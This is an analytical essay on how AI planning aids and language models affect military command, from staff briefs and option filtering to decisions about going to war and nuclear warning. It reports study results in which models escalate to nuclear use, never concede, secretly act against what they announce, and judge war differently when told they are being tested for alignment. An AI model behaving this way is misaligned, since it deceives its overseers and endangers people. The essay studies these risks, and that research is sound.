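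On average, models included 58 per cent of the required points when a single document stated the answer, 49 per cent when they had to combine several facts, and 33 per cent when they had to infer something that no document stated. They were particularly poor at identifying what the commander would need to know before later decisions. About six in ten of their failures on required points were omissions, and fewer than one in fifty were wrong or unsupported statements. For example, one set of documents named seven partner governments, but a brief by Claude Opus 5 mentioned only "willing regional partners". A planner who needs an airfield can't tell from that phrase which government to ask.

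These scores are hard to interpret because no human planners wrote briefs for comparison, so we don't know whether a tired staff would have included more or fewer of the points. The expert planners who marked a sample of the briefs also agreed with one another only moderately. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which sells Donovan, although a top score of 62 per cent does little to promote it.

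*MA-Bench* also tested a different task from the War College game's, one without movement tables or a week of accumulated decisions. So neither later trial establishes that newer models have overcome the three weaknesses. Calculation should be the easiest to fix, because a developer can connect the model to a calculator or route planner. Omitted inferences are harder to fix, because no tool detects that something is missing.

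### Options that never reach the commander

A commander who receives a finished list of options usually can't see what it leaves out. In *The Triage Trap* (2026), Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports Special Operations Command, argues that by determining which options appear, AI can settle a decision before the commander considers it. He calls this danger the triage trap.

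He distinguishes the triage trap from automation bias, in which the commander can see other plausible targets but trusts the recommended one too much. In the triage trap, the software presents one target and filters out the others, so the commander can only approve or refuse. Teaching commanders to be more sceptical may help with automation bias, but in the triage trap even a sceptical commander cannot see the targets that the software removed.

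A little arithmetic separates the two problems. Let *s* be the chance that the best plan is among those the commander sees, and *c* the chance that the commander picks it if it is there. The commander then chooses the best plan with probability

*s* × *c*

The triage trap lowers *s*, the chance that the best plan is among the options the commander receives. Automation bias lowers *c*, the chance that the commander chooses that plan when it is among them. If *s* is 70 per cent and *c* is 90 per cent, the commander chooses the best plan 63 per cent of the time. Even perfect judgement would raise this only to 70 per cent.

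There is much less evidence for the triage trap than for automation bias. The team in the July game at the War College erred by giving too much weight to the plan in front of it, since nobody had hidden the resource limits or stopped the team from making another plan. Talbert describes a training exercise in which AI monitored a hotel's cameras. A man in a simple disguise left by a side exit, and the system gave that camera's video a low priority because he did not match what it had been trained to detect. An analyst found him by rewinding the footage after another sensor suggested that he had left. Talbert offers the exercise as an illustration, not as proof. It also shows that people can sometimes recover what a system has ranked low if they keep the original data and have a reason to look.

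Some designers of planning aids present a short list as an advantage. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper to *COA-GPT*, includes a fictional scene in which the enemy jams a major's communications during an attack. His software offers three new plans, ranked by expected success, and he studies the top two. A short list is sensible under rocket fire, but the major will not know about a fourth plan if the software has underrated it.

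Human staffs remove options too. The difference between them and the software may be smaller than Talbert implies if the software records every plan it rejects, which a tired planner is unlikely to do. The difference may be larger if every headquarters uses the same software, because two human staffs would probably overlook different things.

### The case for more options

Supporters of planning aids can reply that software will often add options. A sleep-deprived staff may develop one plan and a half-hearted alternative, while a program can draft ten in a minute. The fuel shortage at the staff college is a modest example, although the model found a flaw in an existing plan and did not propose a new one.

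Officers seem to use language models to widen their thinking. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes exercises at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College in 2024 and 2025 in which some students had access to a language model. According to surveys and usage data, these students used it most early in planning, especially during mission analysis, and on subjects outside their own expertise. An artillery officer was keener to consult it when planning supplies than when planning artillery. Officers working in their own field often found that its answers repeated what they already knew.

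This is a reasonable way to get help, but it means officers use the model most where they are least able to notice what it has left out. Mission analysis is also where *MA-Bench* found many omissions.

Adding software options to the staff's own can still raise *s* considerably. Suppose a tired staff would include the best plan in its options 60 per cent of the time and the software would do so 50 per cent of the time. If they miss it independently, the combined list includes it 80 per cent of the time. A longer list is harder to judge, so suppose that *c* falls from 90 to 80 per cent. The commander then chooses the best plan 64 per cent of the time, up from 54 per cent without the software. But if the software misses the best plan whenever the staff does, *s* stays at 60 per cent and the commander chooses the best plan 48 per cent of the time, less often than without the software.

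An experiment could test which of these is closer to the truth. Experienced planners with plenty of time would first work through a fictional campaign and agree on a few plans that any good shortlist should contain. Other staffs, some rested and some after a night without sleep, would then plan the same campaign in a hurry, with and without the software. The researchers would record whether the agreed plans reached the commander, which measures *s*, and whether the commander then chose one of them, which measures *c*. They would also save every plan the software generated and discarded. Neither the War College nor the staff college reports having run such an experiment.

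### What a commander loses on the way up

Reports travel up the chain of command, options and orders travel down, and each headquarters shortens what it passes on. For example, a program might examine a satellite image and rate a bridge as 70 per cent likely to be intact. The brigade might then report that the bridge is "probably intact", the division might drop the "probably", and the corps commander would see a green line on a map. If the corps plan needs three such bridges, and their chances of being intact are independent, the chance that all three are intact is only 34 per cent.

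Human staffs have always lost information about uncertainty when passing options between levels of command. Language models may make this worse, because *MA-Bench* found that they often overstated their certainty. When a brief had to list the known facts, models made mistakes that experts had warned about, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact, in 44 per cent of the cases where they could have.

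Commanders can also lose track of where a claim came from. Suppose three brigades each report that a bridge is intact, each report is right 70 per cent of the time, and the commander initially thought the bridge equally likely to be intact or destroyed. If the reports come from three separate scouting parties, the chance that the bridge is intact rises to about 93 per cent. If all three brigades ran the same program on the same image, the chance is still 70 per cent. The two briefings could look identical, so the commander would not know which number to use.

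Software could also carry this information better than people do, because a program can attach a source and a confidence level to every claim and keep both attached through any number of summaries. At the staff college, officers required the model's output to include a confidence rating in a fixed form, such as "High (75–100%)". That keeps the uncertainty visible, but it helps the commander only if claims with that label are true at least three-quarters of the time, and the article does not report whether anyone checked.

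### What a setting can forbid on the way down

McDowell and colleagues imagine planning software that links every level of command. A high headquarters would use it to study hundreds of friendly and enemy plans, and individual leaders would receive recommendations from it during the fight. Users could forbid certain actions or change how the software weighs one goal against another, for example by penalising plans that put soldiers in more danger.

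A setting in planning software could restrict subordinates without appearing in their orders. Suppose a corps planner sets the software to discard any plan with expected losses above 10 per cent. The corps then orders a brigade to seize a crossing by 06:00 and, following mission command, leaves the method to the brigade commander. The fastest route carries expected losses of 12 per cent, so her software never shows it to her. She might have accepted that risk to save another unit, or asked the corps for an exception. No public account describes a headquarters restricting its subordinates in this way, so the danger is an inference from how such software could work.

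A written restriction differs from an omitted plan because the subordinate knows about it. At the Battle of 73 Easting, Captain McMaster could choose to drive past his limit because his orders told him where it was. An officer who sees only a list with one plan missing cannot challenge the limit that excluded it or take responsibility for breaking that limit.

Senior officers may also take over openly. Under Hill and Niemi's test, whoever understands the situation best should decide, and a general watching live video of a company's attack may easily believe that he does. He can see the whole battlefield but may not know that the company's drivers have been awake for 30 hours.

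Until now, a general's limited time has protected subordinates from much of this interference. Suppose a corps has 30 battalions and each faces four important decisions an hour. If the general spent two minutes on each decision, one hour's decisions would take him four hours, so he has to leave most of them to his subordinates. Software that ranks every battalion's plans by the general's priorities could influence all 120 decisions without taking any more of his time, so centralisation would no longer require him to interfere in person.

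McDowell and colleagues expect linked planning software to have nearly the opposite effect. They think it would help leaders predict what other units will do when jamming cuts communications, and so coordinate with fewer messages. They also think it would let lower-level leaders take more of the battle into account. The same software could increase or reduce a battalion commander's freedom, depending on whether it explains the corps's purpose and lets him depart from the corps's preferred plan, or hides every option the corps would not have chosen.

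### Three reviewers with one blind spot

Armies usually expect several levels of review to catch a bad plan. Suppose a draft contains 100 errors, and the brigade, division and corps staffs check it in turn. If each staff catches half the errors that reach it, 50 remain after the first check, 25 after the second and 12.5 after the third.

This assumes that every error has the same chance of being caught at each check. Now suppose that half of the errors are invisible to all three staffs because they use the same system, with the same outdated database behind it. Those 50 errors all survive. The staffs reduce the other 50 to 6.25, so about 56 errors remain, more than four times as many as before. If a share *f* of the errors is invisible to everyone, and each of *k* reviewers catches a share *q* of the rest, the share that remains is

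*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *q*)^*k*

| Reviewers | Errors remaining if none are invisible | Errors remaining if half are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 56% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 53% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 50% |

Adding reviewers who use the same system barely helps. A fourth such reviewer lowers the share of errors missed from 56 to 53 per cent. If the fourth reviewer instead works from different sources and catches half of the remaining errors, the share falls to 28 per cent.

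The comparison is slightly unfair, because a reviewer in the second case catches only a quarter of all errors, while one in the first catches half. But suppose the reviewers who share a system catch every visible error, so that each also catches half of all errors. Three of them together still miss the other half. An army that tested its reviewers one at a time would score both groups the same and expect far too much from the group that shares a system.

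The figures above are invented, but Wilcox and Metcalf describe a similar failure in a classroom. On 1 July 2025, student Army strategists used the Donovan software to help work out an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack. The students never brought up Taiwan in their policy proposals, and Donovan did not prompt them to. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers had mentioned Taiwan, so the students and the software overlooked the same issue.

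Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such software cannot reason about situations for which it has no precedent. One exercise can't support a claim that broad, especially since the students, who could reason about new situations, also missed Taiwan. The exercise does suggest that a model will be a poor independent reviewer if it receives only the papers the staff has already written. Buying a second model from another company may not fix this. In *MA-Bench*, all twenty models did worst on points they had to infer, although they may not have missed the same ones.

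### Can an army keep AI tactical?

James Johnson, a scholar of AI and strategy, thinks that restricting AI to tactical work will do little to limit these dangers. In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), he starts from John Boyd's description of decision making as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Orienting means making sense of observations in the light of experience, culture and circumstances, and Johnson argues that machines cannot do it reliably in war.

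Johnson argues that tactical decisions always have strategic effects, because what happens in a fight changes the politics of a war. Armies may intend software only to analyse information and leave decisions to people, but he expects that line to blur because tired people defer to machines, organisations reward speed, and states fear falling behind their rivals. In his view, software that shapes tactical decisions will have strategic consequences even if no president ever uses AI. He concludes that automation makes human judgement more important at every level.

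Johnson expects much of the burden to fall on junior leaders. In the 1990s General Charles Krulak used the phrase "strategic corporal" for a junior leader whose actions can affect a whole war. Johnson says such a leader will also have to judge whether the software's predictions are reliable and when someone should adjust it. He doubts that recruitment and training can prepare people for this. Under pressure, they might ignore the software or change it without permission, in ways that conflict with what political leaders want.

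The bombing at Amiriyah changed who approved later strikes, which supports Johnson's first step, that tactical errors can have strategic effects. But that strike involved no modern AI, so such effects are not new. Johnson's claim that AI increases the danger requires AI to cause more of these errors, or errors that are harder to contain. Software that speeds up strikes could do this, as could a fault in a program that hundreds of units share. Software that prevents enough errors would reduce the danger.

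Tactical decisions also do not always have detectable strategic effects, and most decisions about which truck to inspect have none. Restricting AI to tactical work can still prevent some strategic effects, even if it does not prevent all of them. A rule that keeps software from drafting a president's options may be worth having because it removes one route to disaster, though it leaves others open.

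Some of Johnson's technical argument is also out of date. He wrote before language models became widely used, and he often describes AI as fixed algorithms for narrow, well-defined tasks. Current models can read about an unfamiliar crisis and write a sensible page on it. His doubts about orientation still partly hold, because these models score low on inference in *MA-Bench*, but there are no human scores to show how much better people would do.

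### Centaurs and minotaurs

Johnson worries about people losing judgement they ought to keep. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, think that machines will direct people in much of warfare, and that there will sometimes be good reasons to let them. They chose the title in reply to Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst who compared human-machine teams to centaurs, in which a human head directs a horse's body as a person directs a machine. A minotaur has a bull's head on a man's body, so it represents a machine directing people.

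They argue that it will often be easier to replace the person who gives directions than the people who carry them out, because AI has improved faster at mental work than robots have at physical work. A program can combine reports from drones, satellites and radios to pick out enemy vehicles, but a robot still struggles to cross mud, clear a building or load ammunition.

Sparrow and Henschke point to civilian jobs in which software already directs workers. In Amazon's warehouses, it tells workers what to fetch and where to find it. They would struggle without it, because the software stores goods wherever they will be quickest to collect. Many truck drivers also follow routes set by software, while sensors monitor their driving. Sparrow and Henschke expect faster fighting to create a moral case for the same arrangement in war, because a machine that coordinates units quickly enough could prevent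 friendly fire and keep more soldiers alive.

However, a warehouse is a poor model for a campaign. Warehouse software has a record of where every item is, gets feedback within minutes on whether a worker found it, and has no opponent moving the shelves. People also decide what the warehouse is for. The comparison suits a program that tells a platoon which street to take, but not one that decides whether the campaign needs the city.

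Wilcox and Metcalf object to commanders becoming subordinate to AI. They argue that models with the weaknesses they saw in 2025 are not good enough to justify it, and that command requires a person who bears moral responsibility for violence. Improvements in the models could overcome the first objection but not the second. Sparrow and Henschke could reply, though, that a human commander might responsibly choose to let software direct part of a battle, much as a captain lets an autopilot steer a ship.

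The Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs* claims that combining people and AI will produce faster and more accurate strategic decisions. That may be true, but Vaccaro and colleagues' results are a reason to ask for evidence about strategic decisions in particular.

Sparrow and Henschke's reasoning also applies differently at different levels of command. A company needs people to drive, carry, dig and search, and robots do these things badly, so software could plausibly direct the soldiers who do them. An operational headquarters does mostly mental work. If machines are better at mental work than physical work, their reasoning implies that the headquarters will have fewer officers for software to direct. Those who remain may still be formally in charge, but if they can only approve the single plan that the software shows them, they are not leading the team as the human in Scharre's centaur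 does.

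## Can AI analysis improve strategic decisions?

Above the operational headquarters, political leaders and their advisers decide whether to fight. The economist Avi Goldfarb and the international security scholar Jon Lindsay argue that AI will leave most of this work to people. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they conclude that the more armed forces rely on AI, the more important people become in war.

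### Prediction and judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay's *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), an earlier version, argues that a decision needs data, a prediction, a judgement and an action. Prediction means filling in missing information, so it includes identifying the object in a blurred photograph as well as forecasting the weather. Judgement means deciding what matters and how much each possible result is worth. Machine learning has made prediction much cheaper, and the paper argues that this raises demand for the good data and human judgement that go with it, as cheaper bread raises demand for butter.

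People can sometimes write down their judgement in advance. If a diagnosis always leads to the same treatment, software that makes the diagnosis can also choose the treatment. But the right treatment for diabetes or depression varies from patient to patient, so a doctor has to decide each time.

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to take over military tasks where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in much of logistics. They expect people and machines to work together where data are plentiful but goals are hard to settle, as in intelligence and planning. Automating a task with clear goals but poor data risks targeting errors. Strategy and command usually involve poor data and disputed goals, so people keep the advantage there.

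A little algebra shows why a forecast alone can't decide whether to fight. Suppose victory would be worth *G* to a leader, defeat would cost *L*, and staying out is worth nothing either way. Fighting is worthwhile if the chance of victory, *p*, is high enough:

*p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*)

Better prediction can settle some disputes about war, but only when it moves the estimated chance of winning past somebody's threshold for fighting. For example, an adviser who thinks defeat would be as bad as victory would be good will want to fight if the chance of winning is above 50 per cent. Another, who thinks defeat would be twice as bad, will want at least 67 per cent. If the forecast is 60 per cent, they disagree, and a better forecast of 64 per cent wouldn't change that. They would agree if the better forecast were 30 or 90 per cent.

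Goldfarb and Lindsay's conclusion that people become more important to military decisions does not imply that they make those decisions well. The argument draws on economics and earlier waves of military automation, and neither is evidence of how well leaders judge.

### Few wars, adaptive enemies and divided leaders

Both conditions that favour machines are harder to meet at the strategic level. Governments seldom decide on war, and each case differs from the last in weapons, allies and personalities, whereas a program that recognises trucks can learn from thousands of similar examples.

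Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a clever adversary to respond to good predictions by changing its behaviour. If software predicts invasions from columns of marked tanks at a border, a rival can send soldiers without insignia, as Russia did in Crimea in 2014. Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect enemies to attack human judgement by spreading disinformation and dividing alliances.

Leaders have to agree on what counts as success before a program can predict the chance of achieving it. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, points out that there is no universal scale of military success. For Ukraine, success might mean retaking Crimea, recovering everything lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. The program has to use one of these definitions, and the choice could change its prediction from hopeless to likely.

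However, a decision about war contains many smaller questions, and some of these have plenty of data. A government considering a blockade needs to know how much oil its rival has stored, how many tankers call each week and which other ports they could use. Software may answer these questions well even without a thousand past blockades to learn from. It's much less likely to predict correctly whether the rival's ruler would give in when the oil ran out.

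### What language models change

Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote mainly about software that finds statistical patterns in past cases. Language models in 2026 can also read a treaty, a rival's speeches and a port survey, then write an argument about a crisis that has no close precedent. If a general claims that one port can supply 100,000 troops, a model can check the claim against the port's number of cranes. The shortage of past wars to learn from is therefore a smaller obstacle than it was in 2020.

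An AI model's argument depends on assumptions about how people will behave, and governments fight too few wars to find out how often such arguments are right. In *MA-Bench*, recent models did worst on points they had to infer, and a model may have to infer a secretive ruler's intentions because no document it can read states them.

Language models can also mix judgement with prediction. A forecasting program might estimate the chance of victory at 60 per cent and leave the leader to decide what to do. A language model can also recommend war, which implies a judgement about how many deaths the aim is worth. A leader who follows the advice adopts that judgement, perhaps without noticing.

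So it is no longer true that machines can supply only predictions. The argument that people should supply the judgement is stronger, because it doesn't depend on what machines can do. Voters can remove a president whose aims they reject, and a model that recommends a war suffers none of the consequences.

### The case for an AI adviser

A 2026 special issue of the journal *Cambridge Forum on AI* is about AI and the decision to go to war. In the introduction, *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) call direct use of AI in such decisions imminent and inevitable, but accept that this is speculation. They mention reports that the consultancy Rhombus Power and contractors working with US special forces have tested systems that try to predict attacks. In another article in the issue, *Technology and tactics*, Assaad and Williams (2026) write that they know of no use of AI in resort-to-force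 decisions except indirectly, through intelligence work. The debate is therefore mostly about what would happen if AI were used directly in these decisions.

There is some reason to want AI's help with strategic decisions, because people have often made them badly. Renic, who opposes such systems, calls the human record dismal. Governments have repeatedly overestimated their chances of victory and underestimated the cost of war, and they have gone to war out of fear or for revenge. Experts can also be too pessimistic about a country's chances. In February 2022, many in Russia and the West expected Ukraine to collapse quickly.

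In Erskine and Miller's summary of the optimistic case, AI could help senior commanders narrow and rank their options, picture how events might unfold, and offset tiredness and emotion. Narrowing the options also carries a risk, because this is how the triage trap works. Using AI to critique a plan that people have already made is more attractive.

An AI critic could challenge a leader's intuition. Presidents rarely face the same kind of crisis often enough to learn from their mistakes, so by Kahneman and Klein's test, their first impressions of how a rival will react deserve little trust. An AI critic could also suggest more options. In the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President John F. Kennedy at first leaned towards an air strike and settled on a naval blockade only after days of argument. An AI that suggested a blockade in the first hour could have helped.

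AI analysis could also expose assumptions. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American leaders treated it as nearly certain that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons. Without determining whether the weapons existed, a program could have listed every claim in the case for war that depended on this assumption, traced each to its source, and pointed out where several reports came from one informant.

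A critic also needs less accuracy than an adviser who recommends an action. A model that recommended the right action only two times in ten would be dangerous. But if a model raises ten objections to a war plan and only two are sound, an official who takes half an hour to check each one will find two real flaws in five hours, which is well worth the time when the government has a month to decide.

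The main obstacle may be a leader who ignores advice. Human advisers objected to many of the wars that went badly, and a president who ignored them can also shut down an AI analysis program. Unlike an official, a model has no career to lose by contradicting the president, although its developers may have trained it to give agreeable answers.

### The case against

Renic worries most about false certainty. An estimated chance of success looks precise, but it leaves out factors nobody can count, such as morale and luck. He cites the Vietnam War as a warning because American leaders relied on statistics such as enemy body counts and paid too little attention to Vietnamese history and the other side's will to fight.

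He also discusses NATO's 2011 intervention in Libya, arguing that an AI system would have confirmed that NATO would win quickly. NATO did win, and Libya then collapsed politically. He argues that leaders should have asked what would follow a victory, and that software which optimises the answer to a narrow question draws attention away from the wider one.

These examples are weaker arguments against using language models than against using a program that produces a single percentage. A language model's analysis can cover Vietnamese nationalism or what might happen in Libya after the regime falls, and may do so unprompted. The Vietnam example also shows that people can fool themselves with numbers without any AI. Renic's point is strongest where leaders want a number to justify what they have already decided, because software could give them a more impressive number.

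Assaad and Williams are more concerned with complexity. They imagine a warning system in which one set of models checks sensor data for signs of conflict and another checks news reports and intelligence for anything unusual. The results go into a threat analysis. A leader sees this analysis, and a third set of models uses it to suggest what to do. A neighbour's military exercise could set off the sensors and fill the newspapers at the same time, so that one harmless event looked like two separate warnings. The suggested responses would then be based on the same mistake.

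Assaad and Williams call this interactive complexity. They also worry about how capable the software is becoming and how fast developers change it, since a system that passed its tests in spring may have changed substantially by autumn. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that armed forces that adopt AI will probably need more formal procedures to make it work, which could create more administration than anyone can manage. Governments are complicated without AI too, so these problems should be compared with those of the staff work that the software would replace, which none of these articles measures.

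The last objection is that AI could weaken deliberation. Renic thinks that leaders who treat war as an engineering problem will lose the habit of asking what a just peace would look like. According to Erskine and Miller, an article by Erskine and Davis argues that as officials come to depend on AI systems, the state may learn less from its own experience and become less sensitive to criticism from abroad.

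Nobody has tested these predictions, and the opposite could happen if officials argue with a model and then with one another. The danger probably depends on when they see the model's answer. If cabinet members read it before debating, they may all start from the same draft, but if they write down their own views first, the model can add to them.

### Language models in the leader's chair

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared 214 national security experts, playing in teams, with teams simulated by language models in a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to a later summary by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but the study's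 design remains valuable because later studies often have no human players for comparison.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played the leader of a nuclear-armed superpower in crises over issues such as alliances, resources and regime survival. The models played 21 games, six for each pair of models and one for each model against itself.

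On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose simultaneously from 30 options running from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave the options scores of up to 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more violent one to represent an accident, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew it was an accident.

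| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The figures are the share of each model's games in which it reached a threshold. Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which includes alerts and posturing, in 95 per cent of games. This is not the rate of nuclear use. All-out war was rare. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, once. The rates of tactical nuclear use are still alarmingly high, given that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

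No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Payne suggests that models may learn escalation more easily than surrender during training, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game's design may also have contributed, because every contest ended with a winner and players had little reason to accept a compromise that real leaders might tolerate.

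GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under a deadline. Against rivals, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Its median peak escalation score rose from 175 to 900. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the change.

The games also test the claim that prediction fails when opponents adapt. In games without deadlines, the models forecast each other's moves fairly well, and Claude's predictions missed by 85 points on average. But in one game with a deadline, Gemini was misled by GPT-5.2's record of mostly holding back for 18 turns. Gemini correctly noted that GPT-5.2 tended to threaten more than it carried out, and so predicted a conventional mobilisation. GPT-5.2 instead chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war.

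### How models weigh the reasons for war

Long games make it hard to tell which facts influenced a model. A simpler method is to describe a possible war, change one feature at a time and ask the model whether to fight. *The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) did this with five scenarios modelled on recent conflicts, including a pre-emptive war and a humanitarian intervention. Each scenario had seven features with two possible settings, such as high or low domestic support, which gave 128 versions per scenario and 640 in total. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, rated each version 100 times on a scale from 0 (definitely do not invade) to 100 (definitely invade).

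The average rating for willingness to fight was 35. High domestic support raised it by about 26 points and a high chance of victory by about 23. International condemnation, military deaths, civilian deaths and economic damage each lowered it by roughly 5 to 10 points, with civilian deaths having the smallest effect. Other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also generally gave the most weight to domestic support and the chance of victory, although their average willingness to fight ranged from 2 to 39.

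The small effect of civilian deaths is weaker evidence of indifference to civilians than it seems, because a factor's measured effect depends on how far apart the researcher places its two settings. The settings for civilian deaths were at most 5,000 and at least 10,000, while those for domestic support were 25 and 65 per cent. A model could give civilian deaths great weight and still treat 5,000 and 10,000 deaths as similarly terrible.

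A newer experiment covers models released up to the summer of 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models about a war to force another government to change its policy. Five features of the scenario could each be low or high, giving 32 versions, and every model rated each version ten times. Each model then repeated the ratings with an opening sentence saying that it was being tested for alignment with human values, which brought the total to 12,800 ratings.

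The added sentence lowered the models' average willingness to start the war from 20.7 to 7.3. Every model's average fell, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's went from 26.8 to almost zero. The factor with the largest effect also changed, from the chance of success for 17 of the 20 models to civilian deaths for 12. This was mostly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support. The weight they gave to civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall.

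Chupilkin does not treat this as proof that the models were deceiving anyone, and neither the low scores nor the drop shows that a model is safe to use. The experiment provided the forecasts, so the models only had to judge whether those forecasts justified war. Goldfarb and Lindsay reserve that judgement for people, and one sentence changed it substantially. A defence ministry's standing instructions to a model would contain many sentences, and officials might not know how each affected its advice.

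### Advising a leader is different from being one

None of these experiments shows what happens when a human leader takes advice from a model. The models in Payne's games carried out their own choices, while a president can reject a recommendation, ask for another or show it to a general who disagrees. A model asked for the best arguments on both sides may also answer very differently from one told to act as the leader and pick a number.

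The missing evidence can be put in a formula. If a model recommends attack in a share *m* of crises, and the leader attacks with probability *f* when it does and *g* when it advises against, the leader attacks in a share

*mf* + (1 − *m*)*g*

of all crises. Imagine that a leader would attack in 10 crises out of 100 without any adviser, and that the model recommends attack in 40. A sceptical leader might attack in 15 per cent of those 40 and in 5 per cent of the other 60. That makes 6 + 3 = 9 attacks, one fewer than without the model, even though the model is far more warlike than the leader. A deferential leader who attacks in 60 per cent of the 40 makes 24 + 3 = 27. The model is the same in both cases.

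Experiments in which models play leaders provide, at best, a rough estimate of *m*. The values of *f* and *g* depend on the person, and other evidence doesn't establish them. The Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* made judgments about targets, not wars, and the officers in Lushenko's survey received no advice to follow. Lamparth and colleagues kept their human teams and simulated teams separate. A wargame could measure both values directly by giving some human teams a model as an adviser and others the same advice from a person.

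A model could also influence a leader without recommending anything. If its summary of the intelligence makes a rival sound more hostile than the original reports do, the leader may decide on war and feel that the idea was entirely their own.

### Nuclear warning

A leader usually has time to question advice about war, but a warning of nuclear attack may leave only minutes. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and the military spends part of that time detecting and assessing it. The decision has strategic consequences, but the time available is closer to what a ship's crew has to identify an aircraft.

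Governments have mostly agreed not to let machines decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Erskine and Miller report that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people should control their use, and that France, the United Kingdom and the United States made a similar pledge in 2022. These pledges do not limit how much of a leader's information comes from software.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a handful of missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm because, according to the Stanley Center, he reasoned that a real American attack would involve a massive salvo. Another officer might have trusted the system and reported an attack. The Stanley Center adds that an officer today might be less willing to question the machine. This is plausible given the evidence on automation bias,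 but one case can't show how officers usually behave.

Petrov was right to be suspicious of the alarm because nuclear attacks are so rare. The real error rates are secret, but if the chance of an attack on an ordinary night is 1 in 100,000, and the system detects every attack but gives a false alarm one night in 1,000, an alarm has only about a 1 per cent chance of being real. Even if AI made false alarms a hundred times rarer, that chance would rise to only about 50 per cent.

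In a severe crisis, the chance of attack might be 1 in 1,000, and an alarm from the original system would then also have about a 50 per cent chance of being real. Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles helps most in this case. If only 1 real attack in 100 would begin with a few missiles, but half of all false alarms show only a few, then the chance that such an alarm is real falls from 50 per cent to about 2 per cent. Petrov used knowledge of American strategy that the system's sensors did not provide. Designers could include that knowledge in a modern model, but it would only be reliable if the enemy did not change strategy.

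Designers of warning software have decades of readings from days without an attack but none from a real nuclear attack with long-range missiles, so they have to simulate one. The software may become excellent at recognising sunlight on clouds or a satellite launch and still fail to recognise an attack that differs from the simulations.

AI could give leaders more time by assessing a warning faster. If the assessment took two minutes instead of ten, the leader would gain eight minutes to think or call the other side. But commanders who get the assessment sooner may expect the decision sooner. There is no time for the slower kind of help, in which officials spend half an hour checking each objection. An article in Just Security observes that decision makers in a crisis have neither the time nor the inclination to check how a model was trained.

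Different agencies may also give a president conflicting assessments. Erskine and Miller note that the United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of which guard their independence and could build their own AI systems. If two confident assessments contradict each other, the president might have no time to find out why. This may still be safer than receiving a single wrong assessment, since disagreement is a reason to wait.

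Whether a leader can safely wait to confirm a reported attack depends on which weapons would survive it. A country with submarines that the enemy cannot find can hold its fire until it knows whether the attack is real, and still retaliate. Erskine and Miller describe how AI could weaken this protection by helping to locate submarines and mobile launchers. They think AI is unlikely to make a disarming first strike possible in the foreseeable future, but leaders who fear that it has may feel pressure to fire before they are sure they are under attack.

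## Which safeguards work, and at which level?

A president with minutes to respond to a missile warning can check little more than an air defence crew can. A safeguard against over-reliance on AI therefore has to fit the time available and do more than make people suspicious. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

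Psychologists have tested several safeguards, but none of the trials compared levels of command. Most used students at simulated controls, and many took place before language models existed.

### Letting people see the aid fail

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 23 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, about half of them also saw it miss two of ten faults, while it worked perfectly for the other students.

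In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only been warned, 80 per cent failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18 per cent of those who had already seen the aid fail. When the aid missed another fault later, the figures were 22 and 18 per cent respectively. By then the first group had also seen a failure, and one failure seems to have been enough. Training of this kind lets people experience the first failure in a simulator, where it harms nobody. The groups were very small, though, and the 80 and 18 per cent probably mean eight students out of ten and two out of eleven.

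The training did not stop students from accepting bad advice. When the aid gave a false diagnosis for the last fault, 74 per cent of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. About a fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair had looked at every reading they needed to prove the diagnosis wrong.

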